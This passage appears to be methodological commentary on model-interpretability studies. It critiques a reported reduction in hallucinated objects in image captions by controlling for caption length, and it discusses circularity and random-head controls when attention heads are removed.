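The model may also just write less, as it did after Sandhu and colleagues' intervention. Their tests with different length limits allow a fairer comparison, between captions of roughly equal length. With a limit of 64 tokens, the original model wrote 49.5 words on average, and 28.0% of its captions had an invented object. With a limit of 128, the altered model wrote 43.7 words on average, and 21.5% of its captions had an invented object. This improvement of about 6.5 points is less than half the 14-point fall in their main test. The share of mentioned objects that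 were invented fell by only 1.5 points, from 10.7% to 9.2%.

A positive result can also be partly circular. If the experimenter chose heads because they add to an answer's score, removing them will lower that score almost by definition. Gema and colleagues faced this objection to their retrieval heads. They also removed heads that add just as much to the correct answer's score but do so by attending to parts of the text other than the evidence. Those removals did no more harm than removing random heads. An equivalent control for hallucination would remove heads that the regression didn't select but that add as much to the false answer's score as the selected heads do.
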